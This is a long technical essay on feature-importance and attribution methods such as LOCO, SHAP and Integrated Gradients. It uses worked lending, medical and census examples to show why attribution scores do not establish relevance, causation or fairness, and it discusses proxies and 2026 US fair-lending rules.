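LOCO(j) = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²].

Here Y is the outcome, μ is the best prediction from all the features, and μ₋ⱼ is the best prediction without feature j. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, prefer a version of LOCO to Shapley values because it takes less computation and is easier to interpret. A LOCO of 7.2 means that the squared error rises by 7.2 when feature j is left out, but they see no comparable meaning in a Shapley value of 7.2.

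The earlier simulation with near-identical pairs showed that LOCO can miss redundant features. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that two perfectly correlated variables both have a LOCO of exactly zero. All five of the lender's income columns also have a LOCO of zero, so deleting every feature with a zero score would remove all the income data.

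Shapley values can also measure predictive accuracy, if v(S) is the accuracy of the best prediction from the features in S. Contributions to this v can't cancel, as explained earlier, so all features that score exactly zero can be dropped together. But a model may not need a feature that has a positive score.

In an example from *MinShap* (2026), X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the outcome is X₃ plus noise. X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known, but they still get positive Shapley values because they are informative when added before X₃. If X₁ and every noise term have variance 1, the Shapley values are 1/3 for X₁, 5/6 for X₂ and 11/6 for X₃, while LOCO gives 0, 0 and 1. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, had already used toy examples to argue that Shapley's axioms can work against feature selection.

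Permute-and-predict measures a feature's importance by shuffling its values and recording how much worse the trained model predicts. According to *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025), correlation between features affects LOCO but not permute-and-predict. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines marginal importance as the improvement from using the feature alone instead of a constant prediction.

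The table shows all of these applied to one case. The outcome equals x₁, which is −1 half the time and 1 the other half. x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and the trained model outputs x₁.

| Procedure | x₁ | x₂ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute interventional SHAP | 1 | 0 | How large is the feature's score in this trained model, on average? |
| Permute-and-predict | 2 | 0 | How much worse does this trained model predict with the feature shuffled? |
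| Average absolute conditional SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much does learning the feature's value change the expected output, averaged over all orders? |
| Marginal importance | 1 | 1 | How much does the feature help when it is the only one? |
| Shapley value of accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much accuracy does the feature add, averaged over all orders? |
| LOCO | 0 | 0 | How much worse does a retrained model predict without this one feature? |

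None of these numbers measures the effect of removing both columns. Verdinelli and Wasserman also define LOCO for a set of features, and for this pair it is 1, the whole variance of the outcome. Someone who plans to delete thirty features can therefore remove all thirty, retrain once and compare the errors of the old and new models on new data.

That comparison still averages over people. If the lender deletes the bankruptcy feature and no other feature is related to it, the mean squared error of the estimated risk rises by only 0.0018, but the estimate for each applicant with a bankruptcy is 0.294 too low. The lender would notice this only by checking the errors for those applicants separately.

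## Why scores are not facts about the data or about causes

Retraining a model without tax returns can show a lender that the returns aren't needed, but it can't show whether a higher taxed income would make default less likely. People still use attribution scores to answer causal questions like this. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists scientific discovery and choosing what to change, such as a patient's medication, among the purposes people have in mind.

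### Kinds of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "irrelevant". In the table, Xⱼ is the feature, X₋ⱼ is all the other features, Y is the actual outcome, and f is the model.

| Kind | Feature j is irrelevant if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | the model's output never varies with it | f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for some g and every x |
| Marginal | it carries no information about the outcome on its own | Xⱼ ⊥ Y |
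| Conditional | it tells nothing more about the outcome to someone who knows the other features | Xⱼ ⊥ Y given X₋ⱼ |
| Risk-based | the best model without it predicts as well as the best model with it | R*₋ⱼ = R* |
| Causal | setting it to a different value does not change how likely each outcome is | P(Y given do(Xⱼ = a)) = P(Y given do(Xⱼ = b)) for all a and b |

The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and R* is the lowest average error that any model under consideration can reach. The notation do(Xⱼ = a) means that someone intervenes to set the feature to a, rather than observing that it equals a. Fairness criteria fit the same scheme, with race or sex as the feature.

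Even the marginal and conditional definitions of relevance can disagree. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone carries any information about the outcome, so each is marginally irrelevant. But each is conditionally relevant, because once one coin is known, the other determines the outcome.

Raskutti and colleagues say that a method "targets" the kind of irrelevance that its users want to detect. It "identifies" that kind only if a zero score implies that the feature is irrelevant in that sense. The answers below apply to exact values, not estimates.

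| Method | Irrelevance it targets | Does an irrelevant feature score zero? | Does a zero prove irrelevance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the outcome | Marginal | Yes | No, it can miss a curved relationship |
| Mutual information | Marginal | Yes | Yes |
| LOCO | Risk-based | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value of accuracy | Risk-based | No | Yes, if v(S) is the best achievable accuracy |
| MinShap | Risk-based | Yes | Only if a feature that adds nothing to one set adds nothing to any larger set |
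| Slope at the input | Functional, near the input | Yes | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Functional, along the path | Yes | No |
| Causal Shapley values | Causal, for the model's average output | Yes, if it is irrelevant alongside every set of other features | No |

Mutual information measures statistical dependence of any shape. Interventional SHAP gives the same two answers as Integrated Gradients, and conditional SHAP offers neither guarantee. Slopes, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP also don't use the actual outcomes, so their scores are informative about default or disease only to the extent that the model is right about it.

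The choice of method can change which leads a biologist follows. Raskutti and colleagues applied twelve methods to data from 461 breast tumours, using 300 molecular measurements to distinguish two types of cancer. Integrated Gradients gave the protein beta-catenin a high score because the predicted probability changed sharply with it. Knockoffs, which target conditional irrelevance, gave no evidence that beta-catenin carried information beyond the other measurements. But they ranked one microRNA highly, even though the prediction hardly varied with it on average.

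### A cause that the model does not need

Suppose a vaccine prevents infection only by raising antibody levels. Half of the population is vaccinated. Antibodies are high in 80% of vaccinated people and 20% of unvaccinated people. The risk of infection is 2% for people with high antibodies and 10% for everyone else. Vaccination then lowers a person's risk from 8.4% to 3.6%.

Vaccination status doesn't improve the predictions of a model that already uses a person's antibody level. The best model outputs 0.02 or 0.10 depending only on antibodies, so vaccination is irrelevant in the functional, conditional and risk-based senses, and its interventional SHAP score is zero for everyone. Someone who took that zero as evidence about the vaccine would wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

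Antibodies are a mediator here, a variable through which a cause has its effect. Raskutti and colleagues simulated two chains of three features, in which each feature influenced the next and only the last one directly determined the outcome. Correlation and the Shapley value of accuracy both gave substantial scores to the earlier features in each chain, while MinShap gave them none. MinShap would be more useful to someone who wants to collect fewer measurements. Correlation was better at finding causes, but only because nothing in the simulation produced a correlation without a causal link.

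### An unrelated feature with a large score

The opposite mismatch occurs with a suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the outcome but helps a model interpret another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a minimal example in which x₁ is a signal plus noise, x₂ is the same noise, and the best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly.

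In medicine, the noise could be age. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model has to adjust for age. Suppose the signal is 1 for sick people and −1 for healthy ones, and x₂ is 1 for older people and −1 for younger ones. Blood pressure, measured from its average, is the sum of the two. Half of each age group is sick.

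| Patient | Blood pressure x₁ | Age x₂ | Output | Interventional scores (x₁, x₂) | Conditional scores (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, older | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Sick, younger | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Healthy, older | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Healthy, younger | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |

For the sick younger patient, interventional SHAP gives the whole score to age. The patient's blood pressure is average for the population but high for a young person, so the score correctly describes how the model reaches 1. A doctor would be wrong to conclude that young people are at greater risk. In a global ranking, age and blood pressure would tie, with an average absolute score of 1 each.

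Conditional SHAP reduces the average score for age, but only to 0.25. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar problem with normally distributed noise. The suppressor's interventional score is proportional to −c(s₁/s₂)x₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of that noise. If s₁ is large compared with s₂, the suppressor can outrank the informative feature. LIME, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance also give the suppressor a nonzero score.

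Suppressors occur in nonlinear models too. In an example from Gjølbye and colleagues, two signals s₁ and s₂ determine the outcome through the sign of their product, and the features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The slope of that product in x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is almost never zero, although x₃ is pure noise.

One remedy, called Pattern, replaces a linear model's weights with the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the table above, this gives 1 for blood pressure and 0 for age. Gjølbye and colleagues extended the idea to nonlinear models with PatternLocal, which fits a simple model around one input and then measures how each feature varies with the simple model's output. Unlike standard LIME, PatternLocal needs representative training data near the input.

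Haufe and colleagues argue that a score should be nonzero only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. They call this the statistical association property and consider it necessary for most uses of attributions. It is too strict as a general rule, because it would require a score of zero for both coins in the earlier example, even though together they determine the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough. A method without the property can still describe a model correctly, but it is a mistake to infer from a nonzero score that the feature is associated with the outcome.

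### Tests on data with known answers

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) measured how often methods highlight suppressors, using images in which the role of every pixel was known. The researchers generated 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths, and each dataset contained 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The upper left and lower left of an image carried information about its class. A distracting pattern covered the upper left and upper right, so the upper right carried no information about the class by itself but helped a classifier remove the pattern from the upper left.

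They trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate at the strongest signal, and checked whether informative pixels received higher scores than the rest. On their measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6. A version of SHAP that accounts for correlations did moderately well, and Pattern came close to 1. Permutation importance gave more weight to the upper right, which held only the distractor, than to the lower left, which held only signal.

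The benchmark counts a pixel as important exactly when the pixel is associated with the class, which suits Pattern because Pattern measures association. An engineer who wants to know which pixels a classifier uses would want the upper right to score highly. But for someone looking for signs of disease in a scan, a result of 0.6 means LIME's map is little better than a random one at separating informative pixels from the rest.

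In a newer experiment, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. The first had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second had it on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. Networks trained on the first set learned to rely on the watermark. Their score for telling cats from dogs, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

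Clark and colleagues tested whether attributions reveal that a watermark had been a clue to the animal during training. They ran five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, on test pictures with and without the watermark, and measured how much of the total score fell on the watermarked area. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in this share, but whether the watermark had been a clue during training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

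Some of the score on the watermark was probably justified even for networks trained without watermarks. These networks' accuracy measure dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had watermarks, so the watermark affected their outputs. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the scores, which might have shown that the watermark pushed predictions towards "dog". But developers often look at unsigned maps, and here those maps hardly distinguished a network that had learned the shortcut from one that had not.

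### The case for each version of SHAP

The case for conditional SHAP starts from the fact that the interventional version runs the model on inputs that cannot exist. Suppose a model estimates default risk from whether an applicant is over 30 and whether they have worked for more than 20 years. Three kinds of applicant are equally common:

- Under 30, shorter work history: 0.3
- Over 30, shorter work history: 0.2
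- Over 30, longer work history: 0.1

Nobody under 30 has worked for more than 20 years, so training does not determine the model's output for that combination. The table shows the attribution scores for an applicant under 30 from two models that differ only in that output.

| Version of SHAP | Output for the impossible applicant | Age score | Work history score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
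| Interventional | 0.7 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Conditional | 0.1 or 0.7 | 0.075 | 0.025 |

When only age is known, a third of interventional SHAP's average comes from the impossible case. This is enough to reverse the sign of the work history score, even though the two models' outputs match for every real applicant. Günther and colleagues list this sensitivity to unrealistic inputs among the common criticisms of SHAP.

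Conditional SHAP avoids the problem by averaging only over cases that occur, but it can give a nonzero score to a feature that the model never uses. For a vaccinated person with high antibodies, learning the vaccination status first lowers the expected output by 0.024, from the overall average of 0.06 to the vaccinated average of 0.036. Learning it after the antibody level changes nothing, because the model's output depends on antibodies alone. Vaccination's score is the average of the two changes, −0.012.

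Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum regard such a score as an error. They distinguish a model's inputs from the real quantities that the inputs record. If someone edits the vaccination field in a patient's file, the antibody field and the model's output stay the same. On this view, it doesn't matter that some edited files describe no real person.

Sundararajan and Najmi also objected to how conditional SHAP handles sparse data. If no other applicant in the data has exactly the same income, age or account balance, any one of these values identifies the applicant. Whichever feature comes first then accounts for the whole difference from the average, so all features get equal scores whatever the model does. In practice, software has to smooth over similar applicants, so the scores also depend on the smoothing method.

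In their 2020 paper *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argued that the choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. They favoured the interventional version for explaining a credit model, where the aim is to learn which features the model uses. For biological discovery they favoured the conditional version, which spreads attribution over correlated features that may all carry information about the outcome.

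That is a reasonable way to divide their uses, but "true to the data" overstates what conditional SHAP shows. In the disease example, conditional SHAP gave age a score of 0.5 for the sick younger patient, although age and the disease were independent. Interventional SHAP is better suited to finding out which inputs a model uses, provided the user also checks how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Neither version can replace a direct analysis of the outcomes.

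### When a causal reading would hold

Interventional SHAP scores measure the effect of changing the model's inputs, although the name can lead people to read them as causal effects in the world. In the disease example, editing the age field alone changes the model's output. If the patient actually aged, their blood pressure would also rise and the output would stay the same, and ageing would not affect whether they have the disease.

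Scores based on the actual outcomes can mislead about causes as well. Martin and Haufe consider a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise,

where C is the grams of carbohydrate in the breakfast, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Take a reading of 125. After 100 grams of carbohydrate, this is exactly what one would expect from a healthy patient, and the probability of diabetes is below 0.01%. After 10 grams, a healthy patient would average only 89, and the probability is about 99%.

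A large breakfast gets a negative score for diabetes because it is another possible explanation for a high glucose reading. Someone who saw only the scores could conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose a version, cc-Shapley, that treats the other features as if someone had set them from outside. If someone set the glucose level directly, breakfast would provide no information about diabetes, so it scores zero.

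The calculation requires a causal diagram showing that breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, and data alone generally cannot establish one. Causal Shapley values, which Raskutti and colleagues discuss, also need a diagram. Their value function is the model's average output when someone sets the features in S and any features affected by those in S change in response. If vaccination raises antibodies, vaccination's score is −0.012 for the vaccinated person with high antibodies. If healthier people merely tend both to get vaccinated and to have high antibodies, the score is zero. The data could be identical in both cases, and conditional SHAP would give −0.012 in each.

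Randomisation can take the place of a diagram for some questions. Raskutti and colleagues prove that marginal and causal irrelevance coincide for a feature under three conditions:

- Randomisation: the feature's value is independent of how each person would respond to any value of it, as when researchers assign it by lot.
- Consistency: the outcome of a person who receives a value is the outcome that assigning them that value would produce.
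- Positivity: every value under study has a chance of being assigned.

If researchers assign the vaccine at random, the difference between infection rates of 8.4% and 3.6% is its causal effect. But random assignment doesn't make the scores measures of causal effect. Vaccination still has an interventional SHAP score of zero in a model that includes antibodies. To estimate the vaccine's full effect with a model, researchers have to leave out antibodies and anything else the vaccine could have changed.

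For interventional SHAP scores themselves to describe causes, stronger conditions would be enough. Imagine a farm trial that assigns water and fertiliser to plots at random and independently of each other, and a model whose output equals the true average yield for every combination. SHAP's averages then match what would happen if someone set the known features by hand:

E[ f(x_S, X_R) ] = E[ Y given do(X_S = x_S) ].

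A plot's scores now divide up a real causal difference between its expected yield and the average over all plots. Even so, a zero score for fertiliser wouldn't prove that fertiliser has no effect, because its benefits on dry plots and harm on wet ones could cancel out.

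## Why a protected attribute's score does not show whether a model is fair

Sex and race are protected attributes, characteristics on which discrimination is forbidden or suspect. A lender's model can discriminate between men and women even if sex has a SHAP score of zero for every applicant. This can happen even when the scores are exact and the model never uses sex, because other features may carry the same information.

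### A lender that approves by address

Suppose 100 members of group A and 100 members of group B apply for loans. In group A, 80 people live in the north of the city and 20 in the south. In group B, 20 live in the north and 80 in the south. The lender's model has two features, group and address, but it outputs 1 (approve) for everyone in the north and 0 (reject) for everyone in the south. It therefore approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

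To score a northern member of group A, SHAP needs the average output for each set of known features.

| Known features | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group only | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Address only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when group is the one known feature. Interventional SHAP then draws the address from all 200 applicants, 50% of whom live in the north, while conditional SHAP draws it from group A, 80% of whom live there.

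Under interventional SHAP, revealing group changes nothing in either order, so group scores 0 and address scores 0.5. Conditional SHAP divides the same 0.5 differently:

| Order of arrival | Change when group arrives | Change when address arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Group, then address | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Address, then group | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Average (the score) | 0.15 | 0.35 |

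The interventional score for group is 0 for all 200 applicants, and deleting the group column would not change any decision. The lender could truthfully say that its model does not use group, yet the model approves group A four times as often as group B.

Address is a proxy here, meaning that it carries information about a protected attribute. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) discusses fairness through unawareness, a definition that counts an algorithm as fair if it does not explicitly use protected attributes. Any model without the attribute among its inputs meets this definition, whatever proxies it uses. A zero score for group therefore establishes, at most, fairness in this very weak sense.

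Conditional SHAP does respond to the gap in this example, giving the group attribute a score of 0.15 for everyone in group A and −0.15 for everyone in group B. But conditional scores can also be zero when the groups fare differently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* gives a counterexample in which the protected attribute is the square of the only feature that the model uses.

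Suppose the feature is −1, 0 or 1, equally often, and the model outputs it unchanged. The attribute is then 1 for people at −1 or 1, and 0 for people at 0. Both groups have an average output of 0, so learning the attribute never changes the expected output, and the attribute scores zero for everyone under either version of SHAP. If the lender approves people whose output is above 0.5, it approves half of the people whose attribute is 1 and nobody whose attribute is 0.

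The same work proves that the inference is valid in one simple case. If a model is linear and its features are independent, the protected attribute's scores are all zero exactly when the model treats the groups alike on average and in every other statistical respect. Independent features cannot act as proxies for the protected attribute. Incomes, jobs and addresses are rarely independent of sex and race, so lenders can seldom rely on this result.

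### What different definitions of fairness require

Fairness has several competing definitions, and Raskutti and colleagues interpret each one as requiring the protected attribute to be irrelevant in a particular sense. Let Z be the protected attribute, Ŷ the model's decision and Y the actual outcome, such as whether the applicant would repay.

- Demographic parity requires groups to receive favourable decisions at equal rates.
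- Equalized odds requires equal rates among people with the same actual outcome. A weaker version, equality of opportunity, applies only to people with the good outcome, here those who would repay.
- Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar decisions.
- Counterfactual fairness requires a decision to stay the same if the person's protected attribute had been different, along with everything that the attribute affects.

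The address model has the same zero score for group whichever definition applies, but it does not satisfy them all.

| Definition | In symbols | Kind of irrelevance | Does the address model satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Ŷ ⊥ Z | Marginal | No |
| Equalized odds | Ŷ ⊥ Z given Y | Conditional on the outcome | Depends on who would repay |
| Individual fairness | distance between outputs ≤ L × distance between people | Functional, near the input | Depends on which people count as similar |
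| Counterfactual fairness | P(Ŷ given do(Z = a)) = P(Ŷ given do(Z = b)) | Causal | Depends on whether group affects address |

Whether the model satisfies equalized odds depends on who would repay. If every northerner would repay and every southerner would default, the model's decisions match the outcomes perfectly, and equalized odds holds. If instead half of each group in each area would repay, the model approves 80% of the group A members who would repay but only 20% of those in group B, so equalized odds fails. The SHAP scores are identical in both cases because SHAP doesn't use actual outcomes.

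Individual fairness depends on how one measures similarity. Two applicants who differ only in group get the same decision from the address model. But if similarity is based on income and debt, the model can give opposite decisions to two people with identical finances because they live on opposite sides of the boundary. Raskutti and colleagues represent individual fairness by the slope of the output in the protected attribute, which covers only comparisons between people who differ in that attribute. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the broader definition in the table, where the constant L limits how far decisions can differ between any two people.

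Counterfactual fairness depends on why the groups live where they do. If landlords have kept group B out of the north, belonging to group B affects a person's address and therefore the decision. If group membership doesn't affect address and the two are associated for some other reason, the model is counterfactually fair. The formula in the table, from Raskutti and colleagues, compares decisions across the whole population. Popoola and Sheppard define the requirement for each individual, which is stricter because a gain for one person can't offset another's loss.

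A functional zero, meaning that the output never changes with group, therefore shows only that the model doesn't use group directly. A zero score for one applicant doesn't show even that, because contributions can cancel. Showing it requires zero scores on the shuffled data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend.

No score could show that a useful model satisfies every definition at once if the groups repay at different rates. Let t be the share of eventual repayers whom the model approves, and u the share of eventual defaulters. Equalized odds makes t and u the same in both groups. If a fraction p_A of group A and p_B of group B would repay, the approval rates differ by

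(t − u)(p_A − p_B).

Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero. When p_A and p_B are unequal, it is zero only if t = u, which means the model approves defaulters as often as repayers. Popoola and Sheppard cite a related impossibility result that also covers calibration, the requirement that predicted risks match actual frequencies.

Raskutti and colleagues also describe a criterion that counts a feature as a proxy only if it carries information about the protected attribute that the other features do not. This criterion has the same weakness as leave-one-covariate-out importance. If a dataset records both postcode and district, and each determines the other, neither counts as a proxy, even though either one reveals a person's group as accurately as an address would.

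### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law makes a related distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) explains that disparate impact arises when a policy that looks neutral has unequal effects on groups defined by such an attribute. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) and in housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). In the 2015 case, it described them as challenges to practices that have unequal effects and lack a legitimate rationale.

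Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, translate the two ideas into probabilities. With x for the features that a decision-maker may use, and z and z′ for two values of the protected attribute, there is no disparate treatment if

P(y given x, z) = P(y given x, z′),

and no disparate impact if

P(y given z) = P(y given z′),

unless a business necessity justifies the difference. The address model satisfies the first equation and violates the second. A zero score for group is therefore relevant to disparate treatment but doesn't address disparate impact.

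A score of zero for the protected attribute is incomplete evidence even about disparate treatment. A lender who chose address as a criterion to exclude group B would have acted because of group membership, but the model's scores would be the same if the lender had chosen address without that intent.

A gap between groups does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination either. Grabowicz and colleagues give the example of Berkeley, whose graduate programs admitted women less often than men. Women had applied to departments with lower admission rates, and the process was judged lawful. Some fairness criteria allow for such cases by comparing groups only among people who are alike in an accepted respect, such as the department they applied to.

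Whether US credit law allows disparate-impact claims is in dispute. The regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 had recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977. The CFPB's new rule states that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. According to a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with it. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

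On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the CFPB rule. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). If the rule survives, the address lender's approval gap would not by itself breach the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Mortgage lenders would still have to consider the Fair Housing Act, which covers housing finance and to which the 2015 ruling applies.

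### A model that stopped using sex

Census data provide a close parallel to the address example. *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) compared two models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, one that used sex and one whose output did not depend on it.

The two models agreed on more than 98% of test cases. The score for sex fell to zero, but the demographic parity gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The scores for marital status and relationship rose. Relationship is a strong proxy for sex because its values include "husband". More generally, one can produce a low score for a protected attribute while the disparities between groups remain.

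Begley and colleagues detected the remaining gap with what they call fairness Shapley values, which divide the gap itself among the features. They replace the model's output f(x) with

g(x) = f(x)/p(a) for one group, and g(x) = −f(x)/p(a) for the other,

where p(a) is the share of the data that belongs to the person's group. In the address example each share is 1/2, so g is 2 for northerners in group A, −2 for northerners in group B and 0 for southerners. The average of g is (80 × 2 − 20 × 2)/200 = 0.6, which is the gap between approval rates of 80% and 20%.

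The division by p(a) turns an average over everyone into a difference between the two groups' averages. For interventional SHAP, a feature's fairness value is then simply its average ordinary score in one group minus its average score in the other:

| | Average score in group A | Average score in group B | Fairness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Address | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3 | 0.6 |

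The fairness values must add up to the gap, so if one feature's value falls while the gap stays the same, the sum of the others must rise. In the census data, sex had a fairness value of zero in the second model, but the values for all features still added up to the gap of 0.184. Anyone who looked only at the value for sex would have missed the gap.

The version of SHAP affects how the total is divided among the features, but not the total itself. In the address example, conditional SHAP would give group and address 0.3 each. Neither division shows whether using address is acceptable.

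*FairLint-DL* (2026), which describes a tool for finding unfairness in neural networks, reports a similar contrast for race in the same census data. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the demographic parity ratio was 0.564, meaning that the less favoured group received the favourable prediction about 56% as often as the other group. The paper attributes the difference to proxies.

That explanation is plausible, but these two numbers don't establish it. An importance of 0.010 is small but not zero, and the ratio doesn't identify the features responsible. If recorded incomes differ between racial groups, an accurate model will also reproduce some of that difference. Whether to call the difference discrimination, as the paper does, depends on how fairness is defined and how the incomes arose.

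### Scores for the proxies themselves

An auditor who knows about proxies might check their scores as well as the protected attribute's, but this is hard because a proxy is often correlated with a legitimate feature. Suppose postcode reveals race and is also closely related to income. As with other correlated features, chance in training may then determine whether a model relies mainly on postcode or on income.

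Caraker and colleagues apply their impossibility theorem to this case. They conclude that if a protected attribute and its proxy are strongly correlated and similar in importance, an audit of one trained model is no more reliable than "a coin flip" about which matters more. With three protected attributes, each with an unstable proxy, the probability of getting all three comparisons right would be (1/2)³, or 12.5%, if the errors are independent. They again recommend averaging scores over many separately trained models.

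The coin flip describes the training procedure better than it describes a particular model. If one model relies on postcode and its retrained successor relies on income, audits of the two could both be correct and still reach opposite conclusions. A regulator deciding whether a lender may use the first model needs that model's scores, while scores averaged across retrained models help show whether the lender's data and training method tend to produce models that rely on postcode. In either case, the approval rates for each racial group have to be calculated from the decisions.

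### How categories change the scores

The score for a protected attribute also depends on how the data record it. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested this with models that again predicted whether a person's income was above $50,000, using census records for 46,144 people in Virginia. They replaced exact ages with 5 or 10 age ranges, trained a new model each time, and compared the SHAP rankings.

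For some people, the rank of age moved by as many as 20 places. The data had only eight features, but the rankings were much longer because five features were categorical and each category had its own column. When age had ranked first for a person, it often dropped three to five places. The average score for age was lower when age was divided into fewer ranges, because broader ranges give the model less information about age.

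The score for race also depended on how race was categorized. The original categories were White, Black, Asian and other. Each of the four alternatives kept one category and merged the rest, and all four lowered the average score for race. Coding race as White or non-White lowered the average only slightly, but race was the top feature for far fewer people. When race was coded as Asian or non-Asian, it was the top feature for very few people, but its average score for those few was higher than under the original coding.

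Some of these changes may accurately describe the new models. If a model's race feature records only whether someone is Asian, the model cannot use it to distinguish Black people from White people. It may still distinguish them through other features, and Hwang and colleagues found that merging categories shifted importance from race to other features. They did not measure whether outcomes for racial groups became more equal. A rule that a protected attribute must not appear among the top five features would therefore partly test how someone had designed the columns.

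### When using the attribute removes a gap

A nonzero score does not show that a model is unfair, either. Suppose the same number of people from groups A and B apply to a college, and average ability is 65 points in each group. The entrance test is biased, so everyone in group B gets a mark 10 points too low. One model uses the test mark unchanged, and another adds 10 points for members of group B.

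| | Test mark alone | Test mark plus 10 points for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average output for group A | 65 | 65 |
| Average output for group B | 55 | 65 |
| Gap | 10 | 0 |
| Score for group, member of A | 0 | −5 |
| Score for group, member of B | 0 | +5 |

The interventional scores are −5 and +5 because half of the applicants receive the 10 points, so the average adjustment is 5. An auditor who treated a nonzero score as proof of discrimination would pass the model with the gap and reject the one without it.

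The scores can't show that the adjustment is justified, either. If the test were accurate and the groups really averaged 65 and 55, every mark, output and score in the table would be the same, but the extra points would favour group B. To find out whether the test is accurate, the college needs other evidence, such as how students from the two groups with equal marks perform later. Adding points by group also uses a protected attribute directly, which the law may forbid even if the points correct a measurement error.

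Begley and colleagues observed this kind of offsetting in a trained model. They corrected their income model to reduce the gap between men and women, but the corrected model still used sex. In its fairness values, sex and relationship almost exactly offset marital status and the other features. The correction lowered accuracy modestly, to 84.74% when they allowed a gap of 0.1 and to 82.96% when they allowed only 0.005.

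Grabowicz and colleagues explain why removing a protected attribute before training can create a new problem. In their example, clerks have set interest rates by salary and race, and a lender trains a model on those past decisions. The groups and addresses from the earlier example can supply the numbers. Let z be 1 for group A and −1 for group B, let x₂ be 1 for the north and −1 for the south, and let x₁ be salary relative to the average, unrelated to group or address. The clerks' rule is

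interest rate = base rate − x₁ − z.

If the lender leaves out z and fits a linear model, address takes over part of its role. The correlation between group and address is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the fitted model is

interest rate = base rate − x₁ − 0.6x₂.

Group now scores zero, but members of group B still pay an average of 0.72 points more than members of group A, down from 2 points under the clerks' rule. People in group A who live in the south now pay 0.6 points more than their salary alone would imply, whereas the clerks charged them 1 point less.

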